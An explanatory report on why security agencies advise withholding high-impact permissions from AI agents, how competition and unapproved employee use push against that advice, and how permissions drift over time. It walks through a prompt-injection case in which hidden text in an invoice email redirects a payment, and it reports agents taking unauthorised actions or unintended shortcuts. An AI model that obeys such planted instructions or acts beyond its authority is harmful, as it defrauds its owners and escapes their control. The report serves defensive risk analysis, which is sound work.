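# Restricting AI agents under commercial pressure and unapproved employee use

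## What the security agencies advise and why

An AI agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions and tools carry them out. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code, sort mail and handle purchases. Since May 2026, government security agencies in five English-speaking countries have advised organisations to give agents only small, low-risk jobs and to withhold the access that would let them do serious harm. They advise this in large part because of prompt injection, an attack in which instructions placed in text the agent reads can make it act against its owner. Nobody has a complete fix for it. Organisations may find this advice hard to follow, because rivals may give their own agents more freedom and employees may install agents without asking.

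### An assistant that reads mail and pays bills

Suppose a firm gives its accounts department an assistant that can read incoming email and send payments. An employee asks it to deal with the morning's invoices. Ordinary software around the model combines the firm's standing instructions, the employee's request, a description of each tool and the emails into one long text, which the model then continues. When the continuation has the form of a tool call (a payee, an account number, an amount), the software passes the call to the payments system, adds the result to the text and has the model continue again, forming a loop.

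The model can't access the bank directly, so what it can do depends on the agent's permissions, meaning the actions that the mailbox, the payments system and other systems allow with the agent's credentials. In this report, a "high-impact permission" is one that lets an agent do serious or irreversible harm, such as permission to send money, delete data or change other people's access rights.

A stranger could email an invoice with a line of white text on a white background, saying that the supplier has changed banks and that today's payment should go to a new account. If the AI assistant acts as though the employee had asked for this, it sends the money to that account. The stranger has stolen no password, and the payments system receives a valid order from a valid account. This attack is called prompt injection, in which a model follows text as an instruction when it should only have read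 it as data.

### Why the NCSC expects no complete fix

David C set out the argument in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* on 8 December 2025. He is technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The NCSC does not publish most staff surnames. He wrote for security professionals who, in his experience, treat prompt injection as a new case of a problem they already know how to fix.

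SQL injection is a familiar attack, nearly thirty years old. A website asks for a name and pastes whatever the visitor types into a database command. If the visitor types a fragment of command language, the database runs it. The fix is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the database a command with a placeholder and sends the value separately, so the database never interprets the value as a command. This works because databases treat commands and values as different kinds of thing, and engineers only had to enforce the difference.

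A language model has no such separation between instructions and data. It predicts the next token (a fragment of a word) from a single sequence that contains both the firm's instructions and the stranger's invoice. Developers can train the model to give priority to its instructions over anything in the data that resembles one, mark off the data with tags, or scan it for signs of an attack. David C expects some of these measures to make attacks harder, but he sees all of them as attempts to add a distinction that the technology itself lacks. He is most sceptical of filters that look for known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways, and he warns buyers against any product whose maker claims to "stop" prompt injection.

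He suggests treating the model as a confused deputy, the security term for a privileged component that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable". The designer should therefore assume that the trick will sometimes work and, if the system calls tools, consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to them. If the owner cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the system may be a poor use for a language model.

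Hidden instructions remain a risk even if they rarely get through. Suppose one succeeds once in a thousand attempts, and that attempts are independent. An attacker who sends a thousand emails then has a chance of 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent, of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a firm that watches its logs may notice the early failures, which is one reason David C wants failed tool calls logged. Still, a single success can do harm if the tool sends money, though it hardly matters if the tool only files messages in folders.

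David C mostly hedges his claim that no fix will come, saying there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection the way parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection. He infers this from how the models work and reports no experiment. The claim also covers only the model, not the system around it. If the payments software refuses every account that a person has not registered beforehand, the white text cannot send money to a stranger's new account, even if the model follows its instructions. David C wants designers to put most of their effort into deterministic safeguards like this one, and he points to work by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich on architectures built that way.

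*NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports interim advice that the NCSC published on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had authorised. The agency still advises organisations not to rely solely on safeguards inside the model or the agent framework. It also tells them to consider every credential an agent holds when assessing the damage it could do, including OAuth grants, the stored consents that let an outside application act on a user's account. The NCSC plans to replace this advice with formal guidance.

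### Privileges that drop to the level of the sender

One of David C's design suggestions is that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. A firm would not let a random outsider use its payment tool, so a model reading an outsider's email should not have access to that tool either. The rule came out of a conversation on X between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista.

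Under this rule, an assistant in the accounts department may make payments while it works only from the employee's typed request and the firm's own ledger. Once it opens a stranger's invoice, it may do only what the stranger could do, which is roughly to send the firm a message. David C does not say what happens when one text contains words from a manager, a colleague and a supplier, but the logic suggests that the assistant should have the lowest privilege among them. A forwarded email raises the same problem because the supplier wrote most of it, even though a colleague sent it.

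The rule is simple, but it takes away much of what people want from an agent. An assistant that pays invoices, for example, has to read invoices that come from outside. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* noted that the rule's author conceded it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

### The six-agency guidance

The advice became international on 1 May 2026, when the Australian Signals Directorate published its fullest statement, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The directorate's cyber centre wrote it with the NCSC and its Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, and with two American agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency. The agencies' concerns go well beyond prompt injection and include agents that find unintended shortcuts to a goal, agents that trust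 one another too readily, and logs too tangled to show which component made a mistake.

The agencies' central advice is that organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Organisations should start with clearly defined jobs and widen access and autonomy in phases, evaluating continuously to decide when to expand or pull back. A person should approve high-impact actions beforehand, and the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The agencies also want organisations to ask whether they need an agent for a repetitive task or could drop the task.

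One of the agencies' invented scenarios resembles the accounts assistant. An organisation has an agent manage procurement and, "to reduce friction", gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. Nobody reviews the permissions after launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look normal because a trusted agent did everything. The scenario isn't evidence of how often such attacks happen, but it does show that the agencies regard granting such broad access as the mistake.

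The document gives mixed guidance on how strict to be. The introduction limits agents to low-risk tasks, but later pages cover human sign-off for high-stakes actions and short-lived credentials for privileged ones, which would be unnecessary if agents did only low-risk work. The agencies also note at the outset that agents already support mission-critical functions in infrastructure and defence. The low-risk limit is probably best read as the rule for now, with the later controls meant for organisations that go beyond it anyway. Managers can still cite the document to justify either widening an agent's access or refusing to widen it.

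The agencies do not discuss what a firm should do when its rivals automate faster. The closest they come is the remark about friction and an instruction in the conclusion to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until practices and standards mature. They do not consider what a firm loses by following this instruction when its competitors don't.

The agencies also do not discuss unapproved use, often called shadow AI, in which employees use AI tools for work without the organisation's authorisation. They address developers, vendors and operators, and assume that the organisation knows which agents it runs. They do recommend one relevant control, which is to keep a trusted registry of agents, regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and refuse any agent or cryptographic key that is not on it. This should catch an unregistered agent that carries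 its own key, but an agent that an employee runs under their own login presents no unfamiliar key to refuse.

The NCSC has briefly addressed both subjects elsewhere. In its summary of the guidance, which New Business reprinted, the agency acknowledged "the desire to realise these benefits" and recommended tightly bounded pilots. It published a separate post on unapproved use on 7 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* reported that the agency considers the practice widespread, expects it to persist, and advises organisations to reduce it rather than try to eliminate it, since they cannot block every AI tool. The agency also warned that an attacker who exploits an agent can gain whatever data, services and privileges the agent legitimately held. This applies equally to an employee's private agent and an official one.

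### What the ETSI standard requires, and whom these texts bind

The NCSC refers readers who want a baseline to *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI. Under its provision on permissions, developers and operators of any AI system that interacts with other systems or data sources "shall ensure" that the system gets only the permissions its function requires, and that someone has assessed the risk of those permissions.

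On permissions, the ETSI standard is weaker than the six-agency guidance. If a firm defines its accounts assistant's function as paying invoices, the function requires permission to make payments, and the firm may grant it after the mandatory risk assessment. The standard rules out access the function does not need, such as a payroll login, but it does not limit what the function may be. It also has operators choose their controls with regard to the cost of implementation and their own corporate risk tolerance. A firm under commercial pressure can therefore accept more risk and still conform, provided it has done the analysis. The requirement to keep a comprehensive inventory of assets and their connections is more useful against unapproved agents, although an inventory lists only what somebody has found.

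None of these texts is law. David C's is a blog post. The six agencies attach a disclaimer that their material is general, is not legal advice and should not be relied on in any particular circumstance, and CISA (2026) urged organisations to "read and implement" it. The standard uses "shall" many times, but only to mark what an organisation must do to claim conformity. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw anything that conflicted, but adoption makes it a national standard, not a statute. Estonia's standards body adopted the text at the end of 2025, and the catalogue page for EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists "None" under directives or regulations. A customer can still write the standard into a contract, and other laws, including data protection law, apply to agents as they do to any software. For most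 private firms, withholding a permission therefore remains a business decision.

### Three kinds of restriction

Arguments about "restricting AI" at work tend to run together three rules that have quite different effects.

| Rule | What the accounts assistant may do | What a hidden instruction in an email can still achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on the tool | Nothing; staff read the mail and make the payments | Nothing through this tool |
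| Tool allowed, high-impact permissions withheld | Read mail, match invoices to orders, prepare a payment for a person to send | A false draft, which the person may or may not notice |
| Permissions limited only while the model reads untrusted text | Pay on an employee's request; lose the payment tool once outside mail enters the text | A false summary or draft, but no payment if the software tracks where text came from |

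The six agencies mainly recommend withholding high-impact permissions, and none recommends a general ban. David C comes closest to one when he says that some systems may be poor uses for a language model, but he is judging the task, so the same tool could still be used for other work. Requiring human approval also withholds a permission, because an agent that must wait for a person to sign cannot complete a payment alone. How well this protects depends on how carefully that person checks the request.

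Permissions that look modest individually can be high-impact in combination, so deciding which to withhold takes more thought than just blocking payments. For example, an assistant that can read confidential contracts and also email outsiders can leak the contracts, and a leak can't be undone.

Limiting an agent's permissions only when untrusted text is present would, in theory, block the least useful work, but it requires the most engineering. The software has to track where every passage came from, even after the session ends, because many agents keep a memory between sessions. If an agent saves a note from a stranger's invoice on Monday and reads it back on Tuesday, the stranger's words enter a session that appears to contain no outside text.

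A finding that employees evade bans is only weak evidence that they would evade a rule that lets them keep a useful assistant but requires a person to make the payments.

### Two objections

Critics can accept everything David C says about prompt injection and still doubt that organisations will follow the advice. One reason is competition. A firm that has a person send every payment bears the wages and the delay each day, while a rival that lets its agent pay avoids both until an attack succeeds. That attack may never happen, or may happen only after the careful firm has lost its customers. If managers reason this way, they will relax the restriction, probably one permission at a time and each time with a risk assessment that meets ETSI's requirements.

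The other doubt about strict rules is that employees may work around them, and the NCSC's own findings partly support it. According to CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from 'shadow AI'*, the agency finds that staff often turn to unauthorised tools because the approved ones do not meet their needs, or because policies are unclear or overly restrictive. The work may then move to an unmonitored agent running on an employee's own account, with whatever permissions the employee clicked through. A restriction could therefore reduce losses from the approved assistant but raise the organisation's total losses. How often that happens is disputed, and it depends on how many employees leave the approved tool and how much more dangerous their substitutes are.

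## How competition rewards firms that give agents more authority

Suppose two firms sell the same service, and each must decide whether to give its agents high-impact permissions. The security agencies advise both firms to withhold them. Three quantities determine whether competition makes that advice hard to follow, and a simple game-theory model shows how they combine.

### A game with two firms

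Let b be the productivity gain from granting the permissions, which in the accounts department would be the wages a firm saves when nobody has to approve payments. Let g be the business a firm takes from its rival if it grants and the rival withholds, perhaps because it serves customers faster. Let L be the firm's own expected loss from granting, which is the sum of the cost of each kind of attack or serious mistake multiplied by its probability. All three are in thousands of pounds a month, and each firm's result is set to zero when both withhold.

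If one firm grants agents more authority and its rival doesn't, the first gets b + g − L and the rival gets −g. If both grant it, neither takes business from the other, and each gets b − L. If neither grants it, each gets 0. Whatever its rival does, a firm gets b + g − L more by granting than by withholding, so it does better by granting whenever b + g > L.

| b | g | L | If one firm grants alone | If both grant | What the firms do |
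|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | It gets 6, its rival −10 | −4 each | Both grant and end worse off |
| 0 | 10 | 12 | It gets −2, its rival −10 | −12 each | Both withhold |
| 6 | 10 | 4 | It gets 12, its rival −10 | 2 each | Both grant and gain |

If giving agents more authority brings no productivity gain and an expected loss of 4, both firms still do it, and each ends up 4 worse off than if neither had. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm hopes to win customers from its rival, but neither gains any once both have made the change, and the risk of an attack remains.

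If the expected loss is 12, both firms withhold authority and competition does no damage. But managers act on their own estimates of the loss, and few firms have enough experience of attacks on agents to estimate it well. A manager who underestimates the loss by more than a sixth will put it below 10 and grant authority. If both managers make that mistake, each firm loses 12, the worst joint outcome in the table.

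If giving agents more authority brings each firm a productivity gain of 6 and an expected loss of 4, both firms gain 2 by doing so. If each firm's agents also do expected harm of 5 to customers, for example by leaking their personal data, and the firm doesn't pay for it, the firm still gains 2. But the net effect on each firm and its customers is 2 − 5 = −3, for a total of −6 across both firms and their customers.

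Making the firms pay for that harm would not stop them from granting agents more authority. Each firm's expected loss would rise to 9, still well below b + g = 16, so both would continue, and each would now lose 3. Liability alone would deter them only if it raised each firm's expected loss above 16, far more than the harm actually done.

Real firms compete month after month, which could help them hold back. In the game with no productivity gain and an expected loss of 4, suppose each firm withholds authority until the other grants it, then grants it permanently. A firm that grants first gains 6 in the first month and loses 4 in every later month. Withholding is then the better choice if the firm values each month at least 60 per cent as much as the month before, as almost any firm would. But the threat of retaliation works only if firms can see each other's choices, and outsiders can't normally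 see an agent's permissions.

The game also assumes that customers reward speed and ignore risk. A hospital that audits its suppliers might leave a firm that gives its agents more authority, which would make g negative. The value of g also depends on the task. A customer may well notice a refund that arrives in seconds, but hardly anybody changes supplier because the supplier pays its own invoices a day sooner. For the accounts assistant, g is probably close to zero, and a manager who cites competition as the reason for letting it pay invoices would need to explain which customers the firm would otherwise lose.

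### When one firm's risk depends on another's choice

So far each firm's loss has depended only on its own decision. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, studied what happens when it also depends on the decisions of others. Their main example is two airlines deciding whether to screen baggage. An airline can screen the bags it checks in, but it has no time to screen bags that passengers transfer from the other airline. (At the time, only El Al screened those.)

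In their illustration, an airline that doesn't screen has a 0.2 chance of losing a plane to one of its own bags. If the other airline doesn't screen, there is also a 0.1 chance of losing the plane to a bag transferred from that airline. A lost plane costs 1,000 and screening costs 185. If the other airline screens, an airline can pay 185 to remove an expected loss of 200, so it screens. If the other airline doesn't screen, the expected total cost is 185 + 100 = 285 with screening and 200 + 0.8 × 100 = 280 without it, so the airline doesn't screen. The two stable outcomes are therefore that both screen, at a cost of 185 each, or that neither does, at an expected cost of 280 each.

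This is a coordination problem. Unlike a player in a prisoner's dilemma, an airline that expects the other to screen wants to screen too, so a believable promise can move both to the better outcome. In the two-firm game with b + g > L, a promise to withhold authority doesn't help, because a firm does better by granting it even when its rival is certain to withhold it. Kunreuther and Heal's airlines would be in the same position if screening cost between 200 and 280. Each would refuse to pay for it, although both would be better off if both did.

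The other airline's choice matters in this model because a plane can explode only once. Screening achieves nothing on any trip where a transferred bag would have destroyed the plane anyway. If losses added up, screening would save 200 whatever the other airline did. The model therefore fits one-off disasters involving agents, such as the leak of a customer database that two firms share, better than fraudulent payments, where losses add up.

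Kunreuther and Heal found a stronger effect in computer networks, where one infected machine can infect all the others. If ten neighbouring machines are unprotected and each has a 0.1 chance of passing on an infection, a protected machine still has a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^10) of catching one. With the other numbers from the airline example, the most its owner should pay for protection falls from 200 to about 70, and it approaches zero as the number of unprotected machines grows.

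Agents that deal with one another resemble such a network. An attacker who takes over a supplier's agent can send a careful firm a false invoice from the supplier's real mailbox. However, withholding a permission protects the careful firm better than screening protects the airline, because an agent that cannot pay will not pay a false invoice from any partner. The person who approves payments may still believe the invoice. For high-impact permissions, then, losing customers is probably a stronger reason to follow a careless rival than sharing risk is.

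Where shared risk does dominate, a few firms that invest in protection may lead the rest to do the same. In a later, more general version of the model, also titled *Interdependent Security*, Heal and Kunreuther worked out when a small group has this effect. They proved that the smallest such group is also the cheapest to persuade.

### How many firms run agents that act

The game matters only if rivals are granting agents authority. Official statistics mostly count firms that use any AI, including those that only use a chatbot to draft letters. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 per cent of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. Comparisons with earlier years are unreliable because, as the Federal Reserve (2026) noted, the Bureau changed its question in November 2025. It previously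 asked about AI use in producing goods or services, and now asks about AI use in any business function.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed a supplement to the same survey, with about 117,000 responses. Only about one business in ten responded. Overall, 18 per cent of firms used AI, or 32 per cent when firms are weighted by the size of their workforce, because larger firms use AI more. Among the firms that used AI, 57 per cent used it in three functions or fewer, and 66 per cent used it only to help people with their tasks, without replacing tasks or creating new ones.

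The Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that 35 per cent of British businesses with ten or more employees used AI in June 2026, up from about 12 per cent in late 2023. Only 10 per cent of the businesses using AI called their use extensive. The ONS also cites surveys of senior executives that put AI use at 78 per cent of American firms and 71 per cent of British ones. It attributes the gap between these figures and its own partly to what the surveys measure, since executives report whether their firm uses AI anywhere. Managers who want to believe that all their competitors have adopted AI can therefore find credible figures that seem to support them.

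The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted agents separately in *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a telephone survey of 3,500 businesses with at least five employees, carried out between February and May 2025. Sixteen per cent used AI, and 7 per cent of those used agents, or about one business in a hundred overall. Of the 59 firms that gave details about their agents, 16 per cent were still running a pilot. The figures are old for such a new technology, and the interviewers spoke to whoever was responsible for technology, who may not know what other staff use.

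Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, report much higher numbers from a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026. Forty per cent of respondents at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion said their firm was scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22 per cent. Across firms of all sizes, no more than 12 per cent were scaling agents in any single function, such as IT or marketing. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, and its respondents are not a random sample of businesses, so the difference between large and small firms is more informative than either percentage alone.

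These surveys count agents without separating those that may pay money or delete data from those that only search and draft. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) comes closer to this distinction with data on agents' tools. Stein collected 177,436 tools from public MCP servers, programs that offer tools or data to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. He used a language model to sort them into tools that read, tools that analyse and tools that act, for example by editing files or sending emails. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that act rose from 27 to 65 per cent of all downloads, and from 21 to 71 per cent among tools from registered companies. The number of servers that can execute payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

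Stein's figures show that developers want agents to act, but they are weaker evidence of what firms allow in daily work. They count downloads, and Stein warns that these may mostly reflect what developers are piloting. Software tools made up 90 per cent of downloads, and most of the tools that act support medium-stakes work. In high-stakes occupations, they tend to help with less consequential tasks. Medical tools, for instance, process images but don't authorise prescriptions. Stein also cites a survey in which 68 per cent of people who build agents said they restrict them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervenes.

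Agents that take actions have become normal in programming. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of 128,018 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, found traces of coding agents in 22 to 29 per cent of them. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, then applied the same method to 12,794 projects that began after August 2025 and estimated a rate of 72 to 76 per cent. These are public projects with at least ten stars from other users, and many are tools for AI agents, so the rate for company software could be quite different. Programmers can also usually reverse a bad edit from the project's history, whereas an accountant may be unable to recover a payment to a thief.

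Software firms and large companies therefore plausibly face competitive pressure to give agents real authority. A small firm that believes most of its rivals already let agents handle money is probably wrong.

### What firms gain

In the game, b is the productivity a firm gains by adding high-impact permissions to an agent it could run without them. Nearly all the available evidence comes from comparing firms or workers that use AI with those that don't, or from asking users whether AI helps. This evidence overstates b because it includes gains that a restricted assistant could also provide.

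Even these broader gains often don't reach a firm's profit or revenue. In McKinsey's survey, 80 per cent of respondents who use AI at work said it had made them more productive. Only 37 per cent credited AI with any effect on their organisation's operating profit, about the same as the year before, although more firms were expanding their use of it. DSIT found a similar gap in 2025. Three-quarters of the businesses using AI reported a more productive workforce, but 77 per cent reported no change in revenue and only 12 per cent an increase. All these figures are respondents' own impressions.

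Controlled trials of AI assistance for programmers have produced opposite results. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites one randomised trial in which it made experienced developers on mature code 19 per cent slower, and an earlier experiment in which it made people 55.8 per cent faster at a well-defined task. Both trials predate current models, so neither is a good guide to the size of the gain today. But they suggest that the gain depends heavily on the task, which makes it risky for a firm to infer its own gain from a rival's.

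These averages largely leave out failed projects. DSIT asked only businesses that were using AI at the time about its effects, so a firm that had tried an agent and dropped it would not have answered. One in five respondents to McKinsey's survey said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI.

About 6 per cent of McKinsey's respondents do much better, attributing at least 5 per cent of operating profit to AI and calling its value significant. In most functions, their firms are more than three times as likely as others to be scaling agents. Tinkoff and colleagues also found that these firms more often have rules for when a person must check a model's output, and more often work to prevent unauthorised actions by AI. The wider use of agents could support granting them more authority, but the findings do not suggest that a firm must drop its controls to profit from agents. The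 group contains only 92 respondents, and well-run companies may simply be better at both scaling agents and controlling them.

### Fear of falling behind

Managers may respond more to what they imagine their rivals are doing than to measured gains. DSIT followed its survey with 100 longer interviews, in which many of the firms that had adopted AI said their main reason was to stay competitive. One large company called AI "imperative to survival". The firms believed that they would be "falling behind" without AI and that most businesses already used it, although 80 per cent of businesses in the survey neither used it nor planned to.

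The interviews don't prove that fear drives most adoption. When DSIT asked the wider sample of users and prospective users for their reasons, 65 per cent said efficiency or productivity, which corresponds to b in the game, not g. Most of these firms were also using text generators and had never considered letting an agent move money. But people who adopt AI because everyone seems to be using it don't fit the two-firm game, where a rival's choice makes no difference to what a firm should do. They behave more like Kunreuther and Heal's airlines, whose best choice depends on what they expect others to do. If managers think about permissions the same way, accurate figures on what competitors allow could relieve some of the pressure.

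In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 per cent of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14 per cent reported that it had. The share expecting cuts in the following year still rose to 39 per cent, and 60 per cent expected to spend more on AI. Investing ahead of returns can be sensible, but managers are basing their decisions on forecasts that have recently been too high.

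*OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026) describes OpenClaw, a free agent that can control a user's computer and accounts. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Goldman that giving such an agent more access makes it both more appealing and more dangerous. The security specialists she consulted expected companies to feel pressure to deploy similar systems eventually, though one of them, Ben Seri of Zafran Security, thought large companies would be slow to do so.

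Some firms pass the pressure on to their staff. Tinkoff and colleagues list "best practices" that are more common at the firms reporting the largest gains, including judging employees partly on their use of AI. This practice can work against a restriction, because an employee who has to show progress with AI, and whose approved assistant cannot finish a task alone, has a personal reason to ask for wider permissions or find another tool.

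### What constrained designs cost

A firm that withholds a permission gives up b, so any design that keeps an agent useful without the permission weakens the case for granting it. The bluntest defences make an agent much less useful. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) includes results for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks with hostile instructions planted in the data. Under attack, the model completed 61 per cent of its tasks without any defence and 32 per cent with a detector that looks for injected instructions. In the banking tasks, which are closest to the accounts assistant's work, completion fell from 78 to 34 per cent.

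Other simple measures don't make the agent less useful. Repeating the user's request raised task completion under attack to 70 per cent, and marking outside text so that the model could distinguish it raised completion to 66 per cent, presumably because the model followed the attacker's instructions less often. Neither measure guarantees protection. The benchmark also has flaws that lower every score. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill that the planted text has overwritten, so no agent could succeed.

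CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, restricts the agent more fundamentally. One model writes a short program from the user's request before seeing any outside text. Ordinary software runs the program, and a second model, which has no tools, extracts the values the program needs from emails and documents. An instruction hidden in that text can corrupt a value, such as an account number, but cannot add a step to the program. The software can also refuse to pay an account whose number came from an email.

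*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the CaMeL design to groups of agents, shows a drawback of writing the program in advance. An ordinary agent calls a tool, looks at the result and decides what to do with it. Under CaMeL, the model must write code to handle the result before seeing it, so it needs an exact description of the result's format. The standard tool descriptions in two benchmarks lacked this, and the agents became reasonably useful only after the researchers added it for every tool. The researchers consider this a modest, one-time job, but it may be larger and recurring for a company whose agents use dozens of outside tools that change without notice.

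*AutoDojo* (2026) gives later results for CaMeL and for DRIFT, another design that limits what an agent may do. Across both designs and five mostly small, cheap models, attacks succeeded at most 6.4 per cent of the time. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defence succeeded 50 per cent of the time in one set and 35 per cent in another. When not under attack, the protected agents completed between 26 and 67 per cent of their tasks, while the unprotected Gemini completed 63 per cent. The loss of usefulness could range from slight to severe, depending on the model and the design, so a firm would have to test its own combination.

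None of these experiments covers the simplest restriction, which is to have the agent prepare a payment and a person send it. A firm can estimate the staff time this requires without a benchmark. If each payment takes a minute to check, 60 payments a day take an hour. That hour is most of b for the accounts assistant, and it is small compared with what one successful fraud could cost.

### Rules that bind every competitor

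If every firm in a market must withhold the same permission, none can win customers by granting it, and g disappears. Firms should welcome such a rule when granting the permission only takes customers from a rival. In the game with no productivity gain and an expected loss of 4, the rule raises each firm's payoff from −4 to 0. When granting brings a productivity gain of 6, the rule lowers each firm's payoff by 2, so both will oppose it, even though it spares customers harm of 5 per firm. Industry opposition therefore doesn't show that a rule is a mistake. But if customers faced no harm, the same rule would waste 2 per firm, so a regulator needs some idea of who bears the losses.

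A rule also does little for a firm whose main rivals are abroad, where the rule doesn't apply. A government department has no rivals to lose customers to, so a rule there removes no competitive pressure, and the case for it has to rest on the department's own losses and the harm to the public.

Limits on agents' permissions are harder to enforce than rules on most safety equipment, because an inspector can see a baggage scanner but not a setting in an agent's configuration. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a firm gains 6 if it secretly grants its agents more authority while its rival obeys the rule. If inspectors catch one offender in five, the fine must exceed 30 to deter this. A coordination problem requires a much smaller fine. In Kunreuther and Heal's airline example, any fine above 5 makes screening worthwhile even for an airline that expects the other not to screen, and once both screen,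 neither pays the fine.

Private organizations, as well as governments, could enforce limits. Kunreuther and Heal suggested that the airlines' trade association could require its members to screen every bag and let members refuse transfers from airlines that did not. They also proposed combining insurance with third-party inspections. A large customer could similarly limit agents' permissions in every supplier's contract. Because all its suppliers would face the same clause, none would lose the customer's business by obeying it.

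Any such rule has to define what it forbids, which is becoming harder. Stein points out that a tool for transferring money has an obvious purpose and risk, while one that controls a web browser can do almost anything. Such general-purpose tools grew from 41 to 50 per cent of downloads in his data. A rule against payment tools would not stop an agent from opening a browser and logging in to the firm's bank.

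Stein suggests requiring human authentication for consequential actions such as large transfers. If banks applied that requirement to all their business customers, it would cover payments made through either a payment tool or a browser. As long as agents could not authenticate payments themselves, every competitor would face the same delay, and no firm could avoid it by changing its agent's settings.

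## How permissions widen after an agent is approved

A firm can end up with a powerful agent without deciding to have one. Suppose the accounts assistant at first only prepares payments for a person to approve, as the security agencies advise. The sixty daily approvals take about an hour. In the third week the approver is on holiday, invoices pile up and a supplier complains, so the finance manager lets the assistant pay regular suppliers up to £500 without approval. Nothing goes wrong, and by spring the limit is £5,000. The assistant is also allowed to register new payees, because new suppliers now cause most of the delays. The manager had the authority to make each change and a good reason for it, so nobody broke a rule. But an attacker who hides an instruction in an email could now get the assistant to register them as a payee and send them £5,000 without anyone approving it.

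Security specialists call this permission creep, or scope creep. It is hard to stop because managers notice the inconvenience of a restriction every day but almost never notice its benefit. If a wider permission carries a 5 per cent chance of a serious loss each year, about 95 of every hundred firms that grant it will get through the first year without one, and their managers will feel that experience has proved them right. But a year without a loss is weak evidence of safety, since even if attacks succeeded in 22 per cent of months, about one firm in twenty would go a whole year without a successful attack (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05).

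In the procurement scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, the agent has broad access from launch. The danger still grows as other agents come to rely on its outputs and accept its actions without checking them. An attacker who gets in after a year can probably do more damage than one who gets in during the first week, even though nobody has changed a setting. The organisation reviewed the agent only at launch, when the other agents did not yet depend on it, so the review could not have caught this.

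### Rasmussen's drift towards the limit

Safety researchers described this process long before AI agents existed. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) described work as movement within three boundaries: financial failure, unacceptable workload, and the point past which staff may lose control and have an accident. Staff constantly try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of gas molecules. Managers push them away from financial failure by demanding lower costs, and staff move away from unacceptable workload by saving themselves effort. Both pressures push work towards the accident boundary, so the small variations add up to a drift in that direction.

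Layers of protection make the drift harder to notice. If one safeguard lapses and the others hold, nothing visible happens, so nobody restores it. Rasmussen traced the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge to decisions about ship design, cargo, passenger numbers and docking that people in separate departments made to save time or money. None of them could easily see how much of the safety margin the others had used up.

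If the model holds for agents, permissions will widen fastest where prompts are most frequent and staff are busiest, and new safeguards will weaken old ones. For example, an employee who believes that a filter removes hidden instructions will probably read approval prompts less carefully. Campaigns for a better "safety culture" would slow the drift only while they continued. Rasmussen thought it more promising to show people where the limit of safe operation is and let them learn to work near it.

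Rasmussen worked backwards from disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, so his evidence can't show how many organisations drift part of the way towards disaster and stop. A ferry's stability also obeys fixed physical laws, while the limit for an agent depends on attackers, who may find new methods, so employees can't learn from practice where that limit lies. Agents should still be easier to control than ferry crews in one respect. A crew's habits leave few traces, but a firm can compare an agent's current permission settings with the ones it approved at launch.

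### Vaughan's normalisation of deviance

An organisation can also drift while following its own procedures, as the sociologist Diane Vaughan found when she studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986 because rubber seals in a booster rocket failed, and all seven people on board died. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan recalls that the disaster had initially looked like typical misconduct, with managers ignoring known flaws to keep to a schedule.

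In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), Vaughan concluded from NASA's records, contrary to her first view, that the managers who launched the space shuttle Challenger had broken no rules. The boosters had come back damaged from several earlier flights. Each time, engineers first treated the damage as an increased risk, then analysed it, fixed what they thought was a local cause and reclassified the risk as acceptable. That decision became the baseline for judging the next case. Most flights showed no such damage, and it worsened in small steps, so the engineers never got a clear warning. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

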